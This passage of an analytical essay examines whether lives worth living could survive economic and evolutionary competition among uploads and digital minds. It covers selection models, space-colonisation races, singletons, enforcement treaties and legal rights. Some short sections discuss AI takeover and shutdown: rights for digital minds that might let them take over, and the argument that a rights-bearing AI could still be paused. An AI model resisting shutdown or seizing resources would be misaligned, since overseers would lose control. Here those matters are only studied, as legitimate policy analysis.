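The model shows that patient people gain wealth, but not that they want anything good. Christiano expected that, by his own standards, humanity's long-term wishes after reflection and bargaining would be perhaps ten times worse than his, and probably not a thousand times worse. He acknowledged that he was judging mostly from academics and intellectuals.

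Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, a critique published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, replies that many fanatics also care intensely about the future. The paper models how groups spread using a standard equation from evolutionary game theory:

dx/dt = x(f − f̄)

Here x is a group's share of the population, f is the rate at which it spreads and f̄ is the average rate for everyone. A group gains share when it spreads faster than average. If people who share Christiano's values start at 1 per cent and spread at a rate of 1.5, while everyone else spreads at a rate of 1, they make up 60 per cent of the population after ten steps. (A step might be a year or a decade.)

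Crawford then adds fanatics who start at 0.2 per cent but spread at a rate of 1.8. The share of people with good values grows for the first eight or nine steps, peaks at just over 20 per cent and then declines permanently, while the fanatics' share grows throughout.

No fanatical movement is likely to keep growing that fast indefinitely. Crawford accepts this and gives an example in which a steadily growing group wins. Ten fanatical groups take turns spreading at a rate of 2 and otherwise shrink at 0.8, while the people with good values grow at a constant 1.5. At every step, one fanatical group grows faster than the steady group. But if we treat each rate as a multiplier, over ten steps the steady group grows 58-fold and each fanatical group shrinks to about a quarter of its size.

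The outcome depends heavily on growth rates that nobody can estimate. Fanatics recruit well when people are frightened, and they are readier to seize power and silence critics. People with Christiano's values may reason better and cooperate more easily. But Crawford points out that caring about the far future can make people hesitate, because they worry about irreversible mistakes and doubt their own moral views. A president who cares only about the next election can pull out of a climate treaty without these worries and still affect the next century. Even if people who care about value did gain influence, they might use it badly.

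I find the point about fanatics more damaging than the point about hesitation. Hesitant people could still save, which is all the wealth model requires. But under the same model, a patient fanatic could save just as much.

### Someone who never spends

If we add a third investor to the model who spends nothing, on concerts or anything else, then b = 1 for him. Starting with a millionth of the total, he overtakes the impatient investor after about 680 years and the patient one after about 920.

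If selection favors patience without limit, it eventually favors people who never use what they save, which is close to what the pessimists feared. An altruist can keep up with such people only by spending nothing herself, and then the happy people she is saving to create never exist. If she starts spending while they keep saving, her share of wealth shrinks. Christiano's argument therefore works only if there is a time after which further saving gains nothing.

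It also gives little help to anyone who cares about people alive now. Suppose an upload spends a tenth of her wealth each year on saving other uploads from eviction. They need help now, so she can't invest the money first and give it later. After fifty years, the ratio of her wealth to the impatient investor's has fallen to about a seventieth of its starting value, and she has lost influence as a result.

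Patient egoists might do better among uploads than Christiano expected. He thought preferences about "what happens to me" would eventually die out, at least if people understood "me" narrowly. But selfish people neglect the distant future largely because they expect to be dead by then. An upload who hopes to be alive in ten thousand years can save for her own sake, and if she ever spends the money on a long and happy life, at least that life will have value.

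### Eudaimonians and Locusts

The researcher Carl Shulman identified a time when saving could stop. He imagines two civilisations that start colonising space from neighbouring places at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people living rich, happy lives. The Locusts want only to spread as fast as possible. The Locusts might seem certain to win, because they divert no resources to happiness.

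Shulman replies that the Eudaimonians can postpone happiness until the race is over. Both sides would send out probes that land, build copies of themselves from local materials and launch them at further stars. Each probe needs an artificial mind, star maps and a vast technical library, so an added instruction to create good lives afterwards might lengthen its data by only one part in a billion. Since the data is a small part of the probe's mass, Shulman guesses that the instruction might slow it by one part in a trillion. By the time the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind, and chance differences in the distances between stars would matter far more.

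The expansion of the universe would end the race before a handicap that small added up. It is carrying distant galaxies away, so no probe can ever reach those more than some billions of light-years off. In an endless race the handicap would be fatal, because after a trillion trillion light-years the Eudaimonians would be a trillion light-years behind and surrounded by Locusts. In the actual race, they could even burn whole star systems for extra speed early on, as long as this gained them more resources than it used, and stop as the unclaimed galaxies ran out.

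The instruction also has to stay intact during the journey. Living things pick up errors whenever they reproduce, but a probe can compare several stored copies of its goals and correct any that differ. Shulman thinks this would make meaningful mutations many orders of magnitude rarer.

His conclusion depends heavily on the handicap being as small as a trillionth. If the Eudaimonians' way of life slowed them by 1 per cent, they would end up 100 million light-years behind, about forty times the distance to the Andromeda galaxy. The handicap is tiny only because nobody on the frontier is living the good life yet; the probes carry an instruction to create it, or to obey orders that arrive later.

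One of Shulman's readers doubted that anybody would pay for such an instruction, since the sender would gain nothing personally and probes that only copied themselves would be easier to build. Shulman thought the opposite more likely, because launching the first probes would take an enormous effort, which few people would support if the plan were to build Locusts. Uploads might also have a personal reason to pay, since they could hope to be woken at the destination.

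### Who settles behind the frontier?

Hanson accepted that Shulman's strategy could work for a civilisation that controlled much of the early frontier. The civilisation would have to compete as aggressively as everyone else and use a star system only once the system had fallen too far behind the frontier to affect the race. He thought this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is easier than finding a human who has it.

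Hanson had already described such a frontier in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), a chapter about how our descendants might live in a million years. He gave this picture at least a 5 per cent chance of fitting at least 5 per cent of them. Colonists at the leading edge live hard lives with few luxuries, because any group that slows down falls behind. If every colonist cared only about the race, the stars behind them would hold little but wreckage and abandoned bases. But a group can leave a few settlers behind from time to time and still keep up. Selection works only weakly against this, and the settlers can go on to fill the neighbouring systems.

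This only partly supports Shulman. Hanson expects a settled region's character to depend mostly on what passing colonists happened to leave there, which could be fairly arbitrary. Selection would allow them to leave happy people behind but wouldn't encourage it, so someone on the frontier would have to want those people to exist and keep wanting it throughout a very long race.

The settlers must also be able to keep what they have. Hanson assumes that defending even a moderately developed star system takes far fewer resources than conquering one, because an invader has to carry everything across interstellar space. He allows that destroying a system with long-range weapons might take few resources, even if nobody could profitably capture it. Shulman granted that the need for defence could disrupt very slow plans, such as waiting trillions of years for a colder universe in which computing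 takes less energy, but he thought settlers could avoid this problem by using their resources quickly.

Carlsmith, whose 2025 talk asks whether goodness can compete, is struck by how confidently people tell him that defenders win wars in space. One reader of the talk put the chance that defenders win at about 80 per cent, and therefore thought letting Locusts compete freely might lose around a fifth of the future's expected value. The same reader worried about vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of space that would spread and destroy everything in its path. If a small group could trigger it, others would not be safe even if they owned most of the galaxies.

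Even perfect defences would end only the competition between star systems. Within each system, uploads could still copy themselves, bid for the same computers and outgrow their neighbours. The limit on reachable galaxies stops the race for territory, but patient and impatient investors could still compete inside a single data centre.

### Rivals who like the waste

Christiano and Shulman both rely on what Christiano later called the strategy-stealing assumption, that people with good values can copy whatever their rivals do, so they have no special disadvantage. Carlsmith's example is a utilitarian competing with a machine that wants only paper clips. Both gather resources in the same way until the end, when the utilitarian makes happy people and the machine makes paper clips. If they burn galaxies to outrun each other, both lose something they wanted, so both have a reason to agree to stop.

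Carlsmith's Locusts have no such reason to limit the burning, because they enjoy it for its own sake. Suppose that burning a galaxy makes a probe 1 per cent faster on its way to the next one. The Eudaimonians can copy this strategy, but if they copy it everywhere they have nowhere left to live. An agreement to limit the burning would suit the maker of paper clips but not the Locusts. Carlsmith thinks too many people treat competition with the paper clip maker and competition with the Locusts as the same problem. Better coordination might solve the first, but only restraining the Locusts would solve the second.

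Locusts are an extreme case, and Carlsmith lists more ordinary ways good values could be a handicap. Decent people may refuse to lie or steal, or to use the most effective strategy if it involves suffering or tyranny. Some people will want to protect fragile humans with bodies, spend money on keeping their values from drifting, or stop to think before they act. An upload who won't torment her own copies to make them work faster has a handicap of this kind, and being patient won't remove it.

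Carlsmith admits that his argument is slightly unfair, since it lets him choose the worst possible rival, the Locust, from every imaginable set of values. Perhaps nobody will ever build one. Competitors also can't be put in a single ranking, since a shark beats a gorilla in the water but loses to it on land. But Carlsmith thinks rivals could gradually become more like Locusts even if none start out that way. People who begin to value money or power for its own sake gain a small advantage over people who want to spend it, and those who go further gain a little more.

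How much this matters depends on how much speed burning a galaxy would add. Shulman's answer would still hold if the increase were only a trillionth, but if it were 1 per cent, the Eudaimonians would lose most of the territory they were racing for.

### Descendants who want descendants

Hanson expects selection to eventually replace today's human desires with a conscious desire for descendants. In his essay on evolved values at Overcoming Bias, he describes human desires as a mess of habits that helped our ancestors reproduce in the places where they lived. In more varied surroundings, a creature that knows it wants descendants should be better at working out how to get them. Hanson thinks this holds for biological and artificial descendants, for individuals and whole communities, and under any government that leaves room for selection. If a world government decided who could reproduce, selection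 would favour whoever was best at winning its approval.

Hanson applies the point to altruism. Someone who builds a useful bridge at the expense of her own descendants helps people now but leaves fewer people in the future inclined to build bridges. He asks whether civilisation is better off with more such acts today and fewer later.

Christiano could reply that the bridge-builder needs only to wait. A planner who wants descendants so that they can one day build bridges will behave just like a planner who wants only descendants, and selection can't separate planners who behave the same way. Each argument seems right about a different kind of competition. In an endless competition, the planner who wants bridges may eventually decide to build them, which the other planner will never do. If the competition ends soon enough, that difference might never appear.

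Hanson sees no escape except stopping evolution or slowing it to a crawl. This would take a strong government over all of civilisation, and it would work only until that civilisation met expanding aliens. He thinks the resulting stagnation could make civilisation rot, and he doesn't think the benefits would justify these drawbacks. In a note added the same day, he acknowledged there may be many stable outcomes, including some in which the values that produce the most descendants also produce other things people want. But he thought such an outcome would be hard to maintain for long.

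Millidge gives another reason to doubt that less competition would be enough. When selection relaxes, creatures' values drift by default, and he thinks most of this drift leads to strange results that nobody prizes. Anyone who wants present values to last therefore has to keep them from drifting as well as protect them from rivals.

### What copying keeps and editing changes

Uploads would be much better at preserving their values than any family or foundation has been. A copy of an upload starts with all of the original's aims, and she can keep a scan of herself to check later whether her aims have changed. If thirty million copies agreed to save for a thousand years, the money would not pass to heirs with different values.

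An exact copy of a person preserves her values only as they were when she was copied. Once the copy is running, she learns, argues and makes new friends, and after five hundred years she may value different things even if no file has been corrupted. She could prevent this by reloading the original scan every year, but she would then lose what she had learned that year, while her rivals would keep what they had learned.

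Shulman's race requires extremely stable aims. For half of the Eudaimonians' colonies to keep their founders' aims over ten billion years, the chance that a colony changes its aims in any one year has to stay below about one in 14 billion. Error correction might keep a stored instruction that stable, but such stability is much less plausible in minds that can rewrite themselves. An upload with one chance in a thousand each year of accepting an edit that changed her aims would have a 37 per cent chance of keeping them for a thousand years, and less than one chance in 20,000 of keeping them for ten thousand. At a thousand times human speed, she would experience ten thousand years in ten calendar years.

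Selection for patience would also give the translator a reason to accept such an edit. Suppose she spends 2 per cent of her wealth a year, mostly on concerts and visits to her sister. An edit that dulled her desire for both would let her spend 1 per cent, and she would become the patient investor who owns nearly everything after a thousand years. She might intend to reverse the edit once she was rich, but the edited woman would hardly miss the concerts and might see no reason to change back.

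She could store an unedited scan of herself before she began, with instructions to wake it when the saving was over. This would cost very little. A contributor to a later forum discussion suggested that a fast-expanding civilisation could also look after slower minds by storing them until it had finished expanding. The scan would keep its love of music for as long as somebody maintained the storage. But the edited woman would own the computer, so the scan would wake only if she wanted to run it.

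## What rules could protect valued lives, and who could enforce them?

A law could require the edited woman to wake her stored scan on an agreed date, but it would work only if a court could make her obey. Any rule that protects valued lives from competition needs an enforcer, and finding one is usually harder than writing the rule.

Bostrom first considers doing nothing. If minds without love or leisure spread faster, some people may feel that those minds deserve to take over. He answers that if a plague killed every mammal, the germs would have proved fitter, but the outcome wouldn't be good. If competition does favour such minds, he thinks societies could either stop them from arising or change the rules so that people with valued lives can earn enough to support themselves.

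### Changing what pays

Copying errors are easy to prevent, but minds also change when they learn, adopt new ideas, gain abilities or share modules, and nobody can predict all the results. To rule out every dangerous change, a government would have to ban enhancement, experiments and any reorganisation of society. Bostrom thinks such a "fossilized world" would be bad in itself.

Even a ban that strict would come too late, because some people alive today would gladly give up their leisure to multiply. For prevention to work, they would have to disappear from the population, and Bostrom sees no practical and ethical way to arrange that. He rejects prevention as the main strategy but would still use it where the danger is clear, such as a law against building powerful AIs with goals hostile to human values.

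His second remedy is to change what competition rewards. He denies that this means propping up the weak, because who is strong already depends partly on the law. For example, good policing makes skill at burglary less of an advantage.

The simplest such law would ban the outsourcing of mental functions, but Bostrom prefers to tax it and subsidise people who keep human-like minds. Suppose a government taxes rented modules at 2 dollars an hour. The translator's own grammar costs her 7 dollars an hour to run, and a rented grammar module costs 6. The tax raises the rental price to 8 dollars, so she keeps her own. Her own arithmetic costs 20 dollars an hour and a rented arithmetic module costs 1, so she rents it and pays the tax. A ban would make her spend 19 dollars an hour more than the untaxed rental price to keep arithmetic she may never have cared about.

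A flat tax like this saves only functions that are nearly competitive, and those may not be the ones that matter most. If her attachment to her sister cost her 30 dollars an hour in lost work, a 2-dollar tax wouldn't protect it. Officials would need a list of the functions worth saving and a higher rate for each.

Bostrom would restrict minds that lack valued lives only if they threaten the place of people who have such lives. He would use separate tax codes, limits on what these minds may own and, for the most dangerous types, a ban on making them. Other such minds could be beneficial. Robots that feel nothing, for example, could own property and still do good if they added more to the resources of people with valued lives than they took.

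### Why people wouldn't pay for it themselves

Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that a free market would protect love and leisure. The need for a subsidy isn't obvious, because people who value these things can already spend their own money on them.

Nobody enforces property rights perfectly. Powerful minds could rob people outright or persuade governments to pass unfair laws. People with valued lives could steal too, but they would be less productive, so Bostrom expects them to lose more than they gained. Even perfect courts wouldn't help with unclaimed stars, which would go to whoever arrived first.

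Values can also drift. Suppose that each year 1 per cent of people with valued lives lose interest in living that way, while 0.1 per cent of everyone else gain that interest. Even if both groups grow equally fast and nobody steals anything, the share of people with valued lives settles at one in eleven.

The third problem is that the survival of valued lives is a public good, which benefits everyone who cares about it whether or not they paid. Suppose a million uploads all want such lives to continue, and each dollar put into a conservation fund produces benefits that they value at 5 dollars in total. If everyone gives 100 dollars, everyone gets 500 dollars' worth of benefit. But an upload who keeps her 100 dollars loses only a millionth of the 500 dollars' worth of benefit it would have produced, which is a twentieth of a cent. Every upload has the same reason to keep the money, so the fund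 stays empty and each is 400 dollars worse off than if they had all given. They might all vote for a compulsory tax of 100 dollars, because it would make the others pay too.

### Can one region do it alone?

Governments face the same temptation as the million uploads, because each would prefer that another pay. They also compete, and a small disadvantage compounds between regions as it does between firms. If two regions start with equal economies, but a tax to protect valued lives lengthens one region's doubling time from 30 days to 33, the untaxed economy will be more than 2,000 times as large after ten years. The taxed region may then lose its territory or abandon the tax.

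Bostrom concludes that only a "singleton", a world order in which a single power makes the highest-level decisions, could control evolution. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) requires this power to be able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control major matters such as taxation and territory. A world government on Earth wouldn't qualify if independent space colonies were within reach. A singleton could be a government, but it could also be a machine that enforces a few rules and otherwise goes unnoticed, or a moral code whose followers give one another preferential treatment. Once enough people followed the code, outsiders would gain by joining. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that a singleton will eventually form.

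Such a broad definition makes his conclusion less striking. If twenty regions agreed on the same tax and could reliably punish any region that cut it, they would already be a singleton under his definition. His claim is then only that protection fails if any rival stays outside the rules and can outgrow those inside. That seems right wherever protecting valued lives slows growth.

Bradley and Saad criticise a similar appeal to competition. In their story, a company that makes emulations might say it has to mistreat them because less ethical rivals would otherwise win. If every company reasons this way, they create the race they all fear. Regions that refuse to tax themselves until others do are in much the same position. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, still advise the most ethical countries and companies against acting alone to adopt rules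 that would leave them unable to compete. They prefer that many parties act together.

### Permanent allies

Bostrom also describes how some people with valued lives might survive without such an agreement. A war over resources probably wouldn't divide joyful minds from joyless ones, because both would look for allies wherever they could find them. Human alliances shift, but minds that could inspect and control their own motives might be able to join an alliance permanently and prove it. Rival alliances would then bid for uncommitted members. Some people with valued lives would strike a good bargain with the side that won, and the winners couldn't betray them.

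This is a fair answer to the assumption that the less efficient side must die out, as it might among plants. But the bargain protects only people whose support is worth bargaining for at the time, and the war could kill everyone. Bostrom adds that the winning alliance would be a kind of singleton, so he would rather create one without the war.

### How much cheating is tolerable?

McCluskey doubts that the rules need to be enforced so completely. Governments punish drunk drivers instead of banning alcohol, and most large companies put up with some unproductive workers. He suggests that a civilisation might let violators control 1 or 2 per cent of the universe and suppress them only if they became more common. It might also let software run unregulated on a whole planet and check only what leaves, although the record of computer security suggests that such checks probably couldn't be guaranteed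 to catch everything.

Whether his suggestion works depends on how fast the violators multiply. They would take about 240 years to go from 1 per cent of the population to 10 per cent if their numbers grew 1 per cent a year faster than everyone else's, but only about three and a half weeks if their numbers doubled every week relative to everyone else's. McCluskey expects most edits to existing uploads to bring only small gains, which would give the fastest uploads plenty of time to react. He is more worried that the scan could lose what people care about, because cheap copies lacking it could replace people very quickly. He thinks enforcement would then have to be draconian and start early.

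Global agreements have a mixed record. McCluskey's main example of success is the phasing out of CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. He considers the results inconclusive for carbon emissions, nuclear weapons and steroids in sport. He thinks an agreement can succeed only if people agree on what they want and how to measure it, and if detecting and punishing cheats takes few resources compared with what a cheat could gain. Unlike the CFC agreement, which covered identifiable chemicals, an agreement to preserve valued lives would cover something that nobody knows how to measure. Its inspectors would also have to understand almost any piece of software well enough not to be fooled.

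### Inspectors who go back to yesterday

Uploads might make good inspectors. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes groups of related uploads whose members are willing to be deleted for the group's aims. A government could test one officer's loyalty exhaustively, store her and run as many copies as it needed, even one for each of the other residents. A fresh copy would replace each one after a short time, before her opinions could change.

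Shulman thinks such groups could also help two states that distrust each other. Each would contribute copies to joint inspection teams, which would run inside open-source software that protected them from tampering. The inspectors would all see the same evidence, and any of them could raise the alarm. Their messages would be public and too short to hide a code. The states would regularly reset the inspectors to an earlier backup so they couldn't take military secrets home. A government might then let foreigners search computers that it would otherwise keep closed.

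Bostrom and Shulman later proposed "treaty bots", AIs that the parties to an agreement would build to enforce it. If the more skilled party designed the bot, the other might miss a trick hidden in it. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the less skilled party could design the bot and the more skilled party could inspect it, though this works only if the less skilled party is able to build one.

The same loyalty would also help an aggressor. Shulman imagines a surprise attack that would destroy an enemy but provoke retaliation that killed 90 per cent of the attackers. Ordinary citizens would each face a 90 per cent chance of death, but a group whose members accept deletion every day could use captured hardware to replace most of what it lost. Shulman also warns that identical officers could enforce a liberal constitution or "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". A dictator with these officers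 would know in advance that none would refuse an order.

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson replies that shared values are expensive to maintain in large groups. Teams share values more than nations do, and copies who adapt to different jobs may have no easy way to combine what they have learned. If a firm keeps returning to one standard version, it loses much of this learning. He thinks property rights, contracts and trade would achieve most of the same coordination more cheaply. Before being copied, an upload could even agree on the copy's starting resources and agree that its life would end when it could no longer pay.

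Hanson's objection makes it less likely that a single group of copies would take over the economy. It is less reassuring about police and armies, because a ruler may care more about their obedience than their inventiveness. His contracts would also need courts to enforce them and wouldn't stop a region from cutting its taxes.

### A death certificate on the first morning

An upload can benefit from property rights only if the law allows her to hold them. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) reports that the law classes AI systems as objects wherever it has addressed the matter. A judge who regarded an upload as an AI system would treat her as property. Her old identity might not help, because under the United Nations definition the paper quotes, a death certificate ends a person's legal identity. A woman whose scan destroyed her brain might therefore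 lose her name, her savings and her vote.

Legislators could treat uploads like corporations, which states create and may dissolve, or as natural persons, whose basic rights a state must recognise and can't abolish. Some prominent figures in AI, including Yoshua Bengio and Mustafa Suleyman, worry that giving AI systems rights would make it harder to shut down a dangerous one. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (Alexander and Simon, 2026) argues that American law would allow an off-switch even for an AI with the rights of a natural person. Pausing a mind and storing its complete state resembles quarantine or detention before trial, which courts already permit with safeguards. Deleting the mind would be much harder to justify.

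This would allow a fairly humane penalty in a treaty against reckless copying or editing, since inspectors could pause violators without killing them. But a permanent pause is hardly better than deletion for the person paused. Alexander and Simon's argument concerns public safety, so it doesn't settle who should pay to restart an upload who ran out of money.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a case for letting digital people own property, sign contracts and sue humans who harm them. It also warns that some rights could help digital minds take over. One safeguard would be to limit ownership, as Bostrom suggested. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) lists two ways to do this. States could reserve legal personality for natural persons and their institutions, or let AI systems act on behalf of humans but never in their own name.

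Such a law might protect uploads from rich artificial minds, but only if uploads counted as natural persons. It would also be easier to enforce than Bostrom's separate tax codes, because officials could check where a mind came from but have no test for whether its life is worth living. However, a mind's origin is a poor guide to what Bostrom wanted to protect. The law would let an upload who had sold nearly all her mental functions keep every right, while giving none to an artificial mind with friends and a love of music.

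### Bonds and shared votes

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) also propose rules for copying, which matter because a guaranteed income would soon bankrupt a state that let uploads multiply freely. They ask what people would do if anyone could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. They expect societies would limit births, perhaps with quotas or by requiring parents to post a bond that covered the child's needs. If humans would accept such a rule for themselves, it may be fair to apply it to digital minds.

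A bond could greatly change the economics of copying. Suppose employers had to give each new copy 2,000 dollars, enough savings for an upload costing 100 dollars a year to live without working. Hanson's lawyer could still be copied, but her copy would start with enough money to refuse a bad job. Employers would make fewer copies because they couldn't recover the money, and they would probably lobby for a smaller bond.

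Unrestricted copying would also let the rich manufacture voters. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that someone who copies herself might have to share her vote with the copies. If she made 999 of them, each of the thousand would have a thousandth of a vote. That seems fair on the first day, when they agree about everything, but much less fair after a century, when they have become a thousand different people. Deciding how many voters there are is also a problem. *Futures with Digital Minds* mentions programs that run in parallel, merge their memories or lie dormant for long periods, any of which could make a count arbitrary.

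Some owners would break the rules. Bostrom and Shulman suggest limiting the political power of copies made through illegal mass-replication, so that nobody gains by making them. But this would also punish the copies for something they didn't do.

### Who may change a mind back?

Bostrom and Shulman recommend protecting people from harmful edits with stricter standards of consent, limits on certain edits, and a veto for an earlier saved self, much as in Bostrom's safety pact. They don't think consent is enough by itself, because if employers want compliant workers, one unusually compliant person could agree to poor treatment and copy herself into an enormous exploited underclass.

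An employer who keeps saved copies of an upload could also undo her decision to quit. If she resigns on Friday, the employer could load Monday's copy, who hasn't yet decided to leave, and do so again every week. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests a right to leave certain conditions permanently, which would prohibit employers from reloading people who had objected to being reloaded.

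*Can AI agents make law?* (2026) examines laws drafted by AI agents. Rules about consent appeared in 35 of 40 sessions. Most resembled existing human rules on personal data or medical treatment. Some went further and required an agent's consent before anyone returned it to an earlier state, merged it with another, rewrote its values or ended it. According to the study, human law has no equivalent of a rule against forcibly returning someone to an earlier self.

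Such a rule would conflict with the veto. Suppose the translator authorises her saved self to reverse an edit that dulls her love of music. After the edit she is content and refuses to be changed back. If only her present consent counts, the veto fails against any edit that makes people stop wanting to reverse it. But if her earlier consent never expires, a person she no longer resembles can erase years of her life. A short deadline for the veto seems the best compromise, and Bostrom's version of the safety pact allows for one. The saved self could then reverse a sudden loss, but not one spread over 300 small trades.

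### Searching every computer

Bostrom and Shulman argue that a society with digital minds would have to monitor privately owned computers, because an owner could secretly imprison, copy or torture someone inside one. They compare the inspectors to child protection services. But searching an upload's computer could also mean searching her thoughts. An inspector could be a digital mind that reported only whether it had found a crime and then discarded its memories of the search. This would protect her from gossip and blackmail, but not from a bad law, because if the government had banned an opinion, the inspector would still report her for holding it.

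Bradley and Saad imagine a worse form of control, in which a company monitors the thoughts of its emulation, Emma, erases her memories and changes any beliefs it considers dangerous. The company also makes her averse to examining her values or copying herself. A government could enforce a limit on copying in the same way, probably more cheaply than with inspectors. Its citizens would never break the law, but they would lose much of the choice it was meant to protect.

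A singleton could also make its mistakes last. In his 2005 paper, Bostrom notes that when a single state adopts a ruinous policy, others may overtake it, its people may leave, and reformers can point to a better example abroad. A bad singleton would have no outside rivals to correct it, and it could use surveillance and mind control to stay in power for ever. He suggests that a good singleton might reduce this risk by preserving different societies within its borders. Bostrom and Shulman also warn against making permanent choices early, especially those that remove the desire to reverse them.

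That warning is hard to reconcile with another of their ideas. To keep an agreement between humans and digital minds stable, they suggest creating a large majority of contented digital minds who want to uphold it. They discuss whether engineering such wishes would be wrong, and note that programmers must give a new mind some preferences anyway. But if the founders had left something valuable out of the agreement, most voters would have been designed to be content without it.

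Bostrom leaves open whether anyone should promote a singleton now, because it could reduce some risks and increase others, including permanent oppression. The answer depends largely on how quickly competition would harm valued lives. If the harm would take centuries, people could begin with bonds, limited treaties and a right to leave, and correct their mistakes as they went. If it would happen within weeks, the enforcer would have to be in place before the first cheap upload, when nobody would yet know which rules were needed.

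## Is it enough if valued lives survive as a small part of the future?

If no enforcer is ready when cheap uploads arrive, valued lives might still survive as a small part of the future. Uploads with savings could go on seeing their friends and listening to music while other minds and machines took over almost everything else. In Bostrom's account, people with valued lives continue indefinitely, perhaps in undiminished numbers, but their share of the world's wealth keeps shrinking. He distinguishes this from the usual way of being outcompeted, in which the less efficient type loses its resources and dies out.

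Bostrom doubts that people with valued lives could stop their competitors from taking their property in the long run. Even if they could, he would call the outcome a disaster because of the "tremendous loss of opportunity". He compares the competitors to a fire that consumes space, sunlight and matter that those people would have put to better use.

How much uploads with valued lives lose to competition depends on what they would otherwise have had. Suppose they end up with a millionth of all resources, but without competition would have spread so slowly that they reached only a hundredth. Competition has then cut their share by a factor of 10,000, compared with a million if they would otherwise have had everything. Bostrom's aim is to maximise the resources of people with valued lives, or at least to keep those resources above zero. These aims are very different, and someone who cared only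 about the second might not consider this outcome a disaster.

### A millionth of everything

Suppose ten billion uploads lead flourishing lives on one millionth of all resources, and machines that feel nothing own the rest. If every life uses the same amount, all the resources together could have supported 10¹⁶ such lives. If value rises in proportion to the number of good lives, the world has lost 99.9999 per cent of the value it could have had.

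But value might level off as good lives multiply. A simple formula for this is

V = n / (n + k)

where V is the fraction of the maximum value achieved, n is the number of good lives and k is the number at which value reaches half its maximum. If k is one billion, ten billion uploads achieve 91 per cent of the maximum, and a million times as many lives could add only the other 9 per cent. If k is ten trillion, they achieve just 0.1 per cent. So it isn't enough to say that value levels off, because the answer depends on where it does so.

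Some people deny that there is any reason to create extra happy lives. Shulman and Bostrom quote the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people". On a strict version of this view, the missing lives are no loss, since no one exists to be deprived of them. But Shulman and Bostrom point out that it also gives people no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations, which most people find hard to accept.

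Others care less about numbers than about whether humanity's story continues. On this view, ten billion uploads who still argue, fall in love and build on what their ancestors made might keep nearly everything that matters, however large the rest of the future becomes. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* (2026), Fin Moorhouse of the research organisation Forethought describes a related "humanity forever" view, which requires a great future to be recognisably human. Someone who holds it might be less content with the uploads' small share, because a future in which artificial minds make the important decisions could seem empty to them.

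### Why the best futures may be rare

In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill argue that even a wonderful future could fall far short of what was possible. They count a future as half as good as the best feasible one if it is as good as a 50–50 gamble between that best future and extinction. If value rises in proportion to resources, a 1 in 100,000 chance of the best future, with extinction otherwise, is ten times as good as the certain survival of our ten billion uploads.

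Most people would refuse that gamble. Moorhouse and MacAskill share this intuition when they consider a "common-sense utopia", a peaceful world of a hundred billion free and very happy people, but they conclude that most plausible moral theories rate it far below the best feasible future. They estimate that humanity's descendants could affect 20 billion galaxies. If value is proportional to resources, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value.

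Owning everything wouldn't be enough either, because some uses of resources may be far better than others. If the best possible minds got a hundred times as much joy from each unit of energy as ordinary uploads do, a universe full of ordinary uploads would contain only 1 per cent of the possible joy. People could also be wrong about how to treat digital minds, how many lives to create or what makes a life go well, and any one of these mistakes might lose most of the future's value.

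Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate this by treating the value of the future as the product of several independent factors, each a random number between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average factor is 0.5, but the average product is only 1/32, or about 3 per cent of the maximum. Three-quarters of futures are worth less than 3.4 per cent of the maximum.

Moorhouse and MacAskill find problems with theories on which value levels off, which might seem to avoid this conclusion. If the limit applies to the whole universe, which may contain countless alien civilisations, humanity's contribution is so small that its value is almost proportional to its size. If the limit applies only to what humanity adds, the theory needs a rule for combining good and bad things. One option is to cap each separately and add the results. If the caps are equal and one flourishing star system gets more than halfway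 to the cap on good things, one miserable system gets more than halfway to the cap on bad things. A single miserable system among 10²² could then remove more than half of the future's value.

The other option is to subtract the bad from the good before applying the cap. This allows for some suffering, but it means that a million galaxies of joy, a million galaxies of equally intense misery and one pleasant solar system would together make a mostly great future. Moorhouse and MacAskill find that hard to believe.

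MacAskill (2026) later suggests a different way for value to level off in *The Saturation View*: similar lives or experiences add less and less value as they multiply, so variety matters as well as happiness. Unlike Hendrycks's measure, this one gives a second copy of an upload almost as much value as the first. But if an economy filled galaxies with copies of its best lawyer, each new copy would eventually add very little value. Even a joyful and varied civilisation might achieve only a small fraction of the possible value if all its members descended from humans, since it would leave out every other kind of mind. One objection is that the view can favour replacing identical lives with varied ones even when this makes some people worse off and nobody better off. MacAskill replies that few people would spend a very long life repeating their single best moment, even if they could never get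 bored.

### Objections to the narrow target

The five-factor model's low average depends on treating the factors as independent. If all five rose and fell together, the average product would be 1/6, more than five times as high. Some correlation seems likely, because a civilisation that reasons well about digital minds would probably reason well about population too. But competition could also push all five factors down together by rewarding neglect of them.

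Shulman made another objection in the comments on MacAskill and Moorhouse's *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025), a summary of the essay. He argued that if a great many separate mistakes can each ruin the future, correcting one will leave it ruined by the others. He would rather protect futures in which better reasoning, bargaining and wealth lead people to get most things right. MacAskill answered that the objection is strong if there are a hundred such mistakes but perhaps not if there are five.

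A reader of the discussion thread compared the search for an ideal future to sailing for a tiny island that the crew will probably miss. The reader would rather improve the ship so that it keeps moving into better waters, even if it never reaches the island. That seems a sensible priority for uploads, since they could protect friendship and free time without working out the ideal use of 20 billion galaxies.

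Moorhouse also warns against treating a future with only a tiny fraction of the best future's value as if it were barren. The joy and discovery in such a world would be real, and could exceed all the good that humanity has achieved so far. Preserving what people value is a different task from creating as much of it as possible, so ten billion flourishing uploads could succeed completely at preserving it while creating only a millionth of what was possible.

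### Splitting the galaxies

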